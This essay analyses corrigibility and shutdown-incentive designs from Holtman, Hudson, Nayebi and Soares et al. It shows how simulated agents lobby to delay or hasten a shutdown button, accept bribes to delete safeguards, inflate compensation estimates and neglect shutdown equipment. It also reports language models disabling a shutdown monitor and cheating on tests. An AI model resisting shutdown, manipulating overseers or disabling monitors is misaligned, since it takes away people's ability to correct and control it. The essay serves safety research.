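*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps. In each step it can build 10 petrol cars or 10 electric ones. An electric car always earns 1 point. A petrol car earns 2 points until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 points after that. The agent can therefore earn 20 points per step before the press and 10 after it.

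The people press the button at the end of step 6 unless the agent influences them. The agent can build one fewer petrol car, losing 2 points, and use the resources to lobby for an earlier or later press. Its *lobbying power* is the number of steps by which one such action moves the press. A reward's value is multiplied by 0.9 for each step it is delayed.

Without compensation, the agent lobbied for a later press at every lobbying power from 0.1 to 5. At powers of 1.5 and above, the people never pressed the button during the factory's lifetime. Holtman then added a payment equal to the value of continuing under the old reward minus the value of continuing under the new one, calculated at the moment of the press. With this payment, the agent did not lobby at any of the five powers shown, from 0.2 to 5. It built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars after the press.

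These runs show which plan earns the most reward. The simulated agent predicts its world perfectly and picks the best plan without any training, so the runs give no evidence about what a learning agent would do.

### A cap of 50 in the car factory

Holtman did not test a cap, but its effect is easy to calculate. With T steps left, continuing to build petrol cars would be worth 200(1 − 0.9^T) points, and building electric cars would be worth 100(1 − 0.9^T). The exact payment is the difference, 100(1 − 0.9^T). If the people press the button after step 6, T is 19 and the payment is about 86.5 points.

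Now suppose the designers cap the payment at 50. The cap binds until six steps remain, when the exact payment is 46.9. While it binds, accepting the press immediately is worth

100(1 − 0.9^T) + 50 = 150 − 100 × 0.9^T

If the agent delays the press by one step, it earns 20 points from petrol cars first, and everything else arrives a step later:

20 + 0.9 × [100(1 − 0.9^(T−1)) + 50] = 155 − 100 × 0.9^T

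The delay is therefore worth 5 points at the time of the press. The agent gains 10 points by building petrol cars for one more step, but loses 5 because the payment of 50 comes one step later. With the exact payment, the gain and the loss would cancel.

At a lobbying power of 1, an agent that lobbies in the step before the press gives up 2 points to gain 5 points one step later, which are worth 4.5 now. It can then do the same in the next step. Its best plan is to lobby for twelve steps in a row and let the people press the button with seven steps left. Lobbying a thirteenth time would leave it slightly worse off, because the exact payment has by then fallen to 52.2, and the remaining shortfall of 2.2 points, discounted by one step, is worth slightly less than the 2 points it would give up.

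The next table compares different caps. The last two columns show whether lobbying pays in the step before the press is due.

| Cap | Value of one step of delay while the cap binds | Steps left when it stops binding | Lobbying power 1 | Lobbying power 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | Pays | Pays |
| 25 | 7.5 | 2 | Pays | Pays |
| 50 | 5 | 6 | Pays | Pays |
| 80 | 2 | 15 | Does not pay | Pays |
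| 90 | Never binds | – | Does not pay | Does not pay |

A cap of 80 is sufficient for an agent with a lobbying power of 1, because a step of delay is worth only 1.8 points to it when it decides. An agent with a lobbying power of 5 can avoid the whole 6.5-point shortfall with one action that loses it 2 points.

A cap that works in one factory can also fail in a more productive one. If every step produced twice as many cars, the agent would lose 20 points per step by accepting the press. With a cap of 50, each step of delay would be worth 15 points instead of 5.

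The closest simulated case is a run in which Holtman gave the agent only 90 per cent of the exact compensation. The agent could build a second petrol line, run by a sub-agent that would stop when told to. It then lost about 30 points per step by giving up petrol production, and the reduced compensation left about 3 of them uncovered. The agent lobbied twice, and the people pressed the button two steps later than they otherwise would have.

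### Deductions that are too small

The opposite problem arises when the new goal is worth more than the old one. Without compensation, Holtman varied the reward for an electric car after the button press. At 2 points per car, the same as for a petrol car, the agent left the button alone. At 2.5 points or more, it lobbied for an earlier press.

Suppose an electric car earns 3 points after the press, or 30 points per step. The exact payment is then a deduction of 86.5 points. If the designers limit deductions to 50 points, the agent gains 10 points by bringing the press forward one step but loses 5 because the deduction also comes a step sooner. Its net gain is 5 points for each step it hastens the press, the same amount it gained for each step of delay under the cap on payments.

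A limit on deductions can distort behaviour even when the agent has no control over when its goal changes. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe a robot that gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. The robot earns a point for each drink it sells. Humans check 1 per cent of guests, and the robot loses a point for each wristband mistake they find. Its best plan is to give everyone a wristband, including the children.

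When the robot moves from the door to the bar, the corrective payment deducts the value of the drinks the robot expects to sell. The robot then gains nothing at the door by creating customers, and it gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough. But if the designers capped the deduction at 0.99 points per guest, the robot would keep 0.01 points for each extra wristband. Giving one to a guest who looks underage raises the expected penalty by only about 0.003 points, so the robot would again give wristbands to everyone.

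A mistake in calculating the compensation can have the same effect as a limit on it. Holtman tested a simplified version of an earlier formula. It looked back one step before the press, so it counted the cars built in that step. If the agent had just built nine petrol cars while lobbying, the old reward valued them at +18 and the new one at −18, which added an unintended bonus of 36 points. Getting that bonus one step sooner is worth 3.6 points, more than the 2 points the agent loses by lobbying. The agent lobbied for an earlier press at lobbying powers of 1, 2 and 5.

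An agent that wants its shutdown button pressed but can't reach it is potentially more dangerous. Soares and colleagues warn that it might do harm so that its programmers shut it down. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) defends agents that want to be shut down. It argues that this worry is not so serious, and that the desire can act as a tripwire, because an AI that worked out how to escape control would shut itself down instead of harming people. This defence applies best when designers chose the goal and gave the agent access to its own off-button. An agent whose deduction is too small would want to be shut down without its designers intending it, and they might have put the button out of its reach.

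*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) provides some evidence from trained agents. In one simple grid world, an agent earned rewards for picking ripe and unripe fruit. If it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it received an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. With a large fixed reward for being updated, the agent mostly behaved as intended. But when the only fruit next to it was ripe, it often ignored it and went to find supervised fruit to get updated.

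In Hudson's other grid world, the agent had to accept shutdown requests from an authorised source while travelling to a target. Agents given a fixed reward for accepting, whether small or large, almost never behaved as intended. These experiments show that the wrong amount can distort training, but they didn't test whether exact compensation would work.

### Inflating the payment

The payment depends on estimates, and an agent can gain by manipulating them. Holtman found an example, which he calls *virtual self-sabotage*, while trying to prove that his design was safe. To calculate the deduction, the agent estimates how much it would earn if it had only the shutdown goal, which in the factory rewards electric cars. To lower this estimate, the agent can build a device that inspects the agent's reward function and sabotages electric car production if it finds only the shutdown goal.

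The real agent has a combined reward function, so the device never interferes with real production. It operates only in the imagined case, where it lowers the estimated value of electric cars. This shrinks the deduction and increases the net compensation, so the agent lobbies for an earlier press. Holtman's improved design prevents this by calculating both values for an agent with the same combined reward function, so the device cannot distinguish the real case from the imagined one.

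An agent that expects its goal to change also has a reason to distort its forecasts, by overestimating what it will lose or underestimating what it will gain. Armstrong suggests a second payment that cancels any benefit from changing the forecasts.

A cap would limit how much an agent could gain by inflating its payment. In the factory, a cap of 90 never affects an honest payment, which is at most 86.5 after step 6, and it limits the gain from an inflated payment at that point to 3.5 points. The protection weakens later because the honest payment shrinks while the cap stays at 90. With six steps left, an agent could inflate its payment by 43 points. A cap that tracked the largest honest payment for the time remaining would be tighter, but the designers would have to calculate that amount without relying on the agent's estimates.

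### A fixed penalty for altering the reward function

The compensation works only while it remains part of the agent's reward function. Holtman tested whether an agent would give it up for a bribe. Just before step 3, an imaginary creature offered the agent new petrol cars if it deleted the compensation term. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then lobbied to postpone the button press.

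Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function. The agent now refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. Each car was worth 2 points, so the first 5,000 cars cancelled the penalty and the agent decided about the rest exactly as before. The penalty raised the number of cars needed to overcome the safeguard, but it could not protect the safeguard if the offer had no upper limit.

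Raising the penalty further causes other problems. Holtman points out that an agent with a very large penalty would devote a lot of resources to guarding its reward function against unlikely dangers such as meteorites. The agent would also be easy to coerce with threats. Suppose an attacker demands two cars, worth 4 points, and threatens to alter the reward function if refused. An agent facing a penalty of 10,000 should hand over the cars whenever it thinks the attacker has more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of following through. With a penalty of a million, a chance above 1 in 250,000 would be enough.

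### What an indifferent agent neglects

Even exact compensation can leave an agent with no reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working. Suppose an agent is building heavy machinery, and it ends up with 1 point less if the machinery stops safely on command than if it doesn't.

| | Value if nobody presses the button | Shutdown value | Exact payment | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoppable machinery | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
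| Unstoppable machinery | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent chooses the unstoppable machinery because the compensation grows to cover the damage. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens no matter how small the saving or how large the damage. Arbital attributes this to the minus sign in the formula. Anything that makes shutdown go worse raises the compensation by the same amount, so the agent behaves as if it didn't care about the shutdown goal.

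Capping the payment at 50 points would change this choice. A press would then leave the agent with 50 points if it had built stoppable machinery and −950 if it had not. With a 10 per cent chance of a press, the stoppable machinery would be worth 94.1 points on average and the unstoppable machinery −5. But an agent with stoppable machinery would still lose 49 points whenever somebody pressed the button, so it would also have a reason to prevent that. Holtman's 90 per cent payment involved the same compromise. He proposed it because it discouraged the agent from building a petrol line that it couldn't stop, and the weak lobbying was a side effect.

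Holtman disputes part of the objection. He argues that Soares and colleagues assumed a reward function that nothing in the world could change, and that this assumption hides the agent's incentive to protect that function. In his model, the reward function is part of the world, and he proves that the agent has a reason to preserve the shutdown goal as long as the shutdown button could be pressed.

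Holtman's simulations nevertheless show that the agent can neglect the equipment it will need after a press. In one run, the machinery for making electric cars was due to break at step 10, and the agent could prevent this by building one car fewer at step 3. With exact compensation, it didn't, and the factory later stood idle. Holtman fixed this with another penalty of 10,000, which applies whenever the agent could no longer earn at least 5 points under the shutdown goal. The penalty does not depend on when people press the button, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby.

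This penalty also stops the agent from building a second petrol line that it can't shut down. It does not cover a sub-agent that makes only petrol engines, because the shutdown goal counts finished cars. Holtman expects a capable agent to keep control of its sub-agents anyway, since it may want to give them new tasks, but he did not prove this.

How serious these gaps are depends on what designers want from the agent. Soares and colleagues wanted a *corrigible* agent, one that tolerates or helps with correction, including by repairing safety mechanisms and passing them on to any agents it creates. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) considers a narrower requirement, that agents shut down on request and do not try to prevent such requests in specified circumstances. This requirement also allows agents to encourage a shutdown request when their actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.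 Exact compensation comes closer to meeting it than to making an agent corrigible.

A small incentive is also enough to upset the agent's indifference. Holtman gave the compensated agent a way to press the button or disable it permanently. The agent left the button alone when interfering reduced that step's car production by 1 per cent, but always pressed or disabled it when interfering raised production by 1 per cent. Designers therefore have to ensure that interfering leaves the agent at least slightly worse off, for example by protecting the button so that tampering takes substantial resources.

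The formula that Soares and colleagues studied also gives the agent an incentive to have the button pressed when its luck is bad, because it sets the bonus to what the agent expects to earn *given that nobody presses the button*. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the coin has always landed heads when the button isn't pressed. The formula then values the plan at 10 points instead of 5, so the agent behaves as if the arm could prevent bad luck.

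In Holtman's version of this gamble, a win doubled one step's production and a loss reduced it to zero. An agent with the earlier formula gambled even with a 30 per cent chance of winning. With Holtman's payment, which is based on the situation after the coin has landed, the agent refused the gamble at 40 per cent or below and always took it at 60 per cent or above. It still built the arm when it gambled, because the arm was free and came with the gamble.

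Exact compensation can also waste resources. The agent plans as if it will keep building petrol cars, so in step 6, just before the press, it invested in a better petrol line that it never used.

### Accepting updates without compensation

Hudson proposes a different approach that does not require accurate compensation. The agent can refuse any update without penalty, and the designers reward each action according to how well it would turn out if the agent refused the update. They add a small bonus δ for accepting. The agent receives this reward when it chooses an action and ignores later rewards.

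Suppose an agent can walk straight to a target or first detour to disable a shutdown signal. If it refused all updates, the direct route would be worth 10 points and the detour 9. With δ at 0.1, the rewards are as follows.

| Route | Refuse updates | Accept updates |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 10.1 |
| Detour to disable the signal | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent does best by going directly and accepting any update. The detour has no advantage because the estimated values already assume that the agent can refuse without penalty. The bonus can be any positive amount, so a cap on it would do no harm. Errors in the estimate for a route also cancel when the agent decides whether to accept, because the same estimate appears in both columns. The designers must still ensure that the agent loses something by disabling the signal, or it would have no reason to avoid disabling it.

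In the grid world with shutdown requests, this method produced the intended behaviour most of the time. Hudson also described the goal in prompts to three language models, which had to write code to pass tests that could be passed only by cheating. The models were told that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When also told that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73 per cent of cases under the ordinary goal and 1 per cent under the transformed one. They tried to cheat about as often under the transformed goal, in 92 per cent of cases. The experiment tested how the models responded to instructions, so it doesn't show how they would behave after training on such a reward.

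### Ranking safety above a bounded task reward

Another approach is to cap the task reward and make the safety terms large enough to outweigh it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, combines five scores. In order of weight, they reward the agent for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The task score must lie between −B and B. If its weight is α₅, the weight on waiting for approval must satisfy

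α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B × α₅

where α₃ is the weight on truthfulness and α₄ the weight on avoiding irreversible effects. Two similar conditions apply to α₃ and α₄.

With B at 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 can meet all three conditions. Acting without approval lowers the first score from +1 to −1, which reduces the total by 14 points. The truthfulness, caution and task scores can together offset at most 13 of those points, so the agent waits. These weights would no longer be enough if a task could earn 100 points instead of 1, and no finite weights would be enough if the task reward had no bound.

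The weights also depend on the mildest violation the designers want to rule out. If a slightly irreversible action lowers the caution score by only 0.01, the weight on caution must be more than 200 times the weight on the task. Otherwise the agent could gain by causing a little irreversible damage to do its task better.

For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the off switch working and tells the truth. Errors in the agent's learned scores or planning proportionally raise the bound on the probability of a violation. With the example weights, a combined error of 0.03 allows a violation probability of up to 7 per cent. The guarantee also requires a person to approve every action, which would be slow for an agent that takes thousands of steps.

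The result for many steps has a much stricter condition. Each safety margin, the amount by which a violation costs more than it can gain in one step, must exceed

2 × B_max × γ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and B_max is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by B. At the car factory's discount factor of 0.9, each margin would have to be more than 18 times B_max. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects is always less than a quarter of B_max, because its own weight is the smallest of the four safety weights. No choice of weights can therefore meet the condition unless γ is below one-ninth, which would make the agent almost ignore the future.

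The condition is so strict because one violation might change every later score, including the safety scores. If a violation could affect only later task rewards, a margin above 18 × B × α₅ would be enough at a discount factor of 0.9, which designers could meet by raising the safety weights. They would still have to base those weights on the total reward the agent could gain later, since a task reward of at most 1 point per step can add up to 10 points over a long run.
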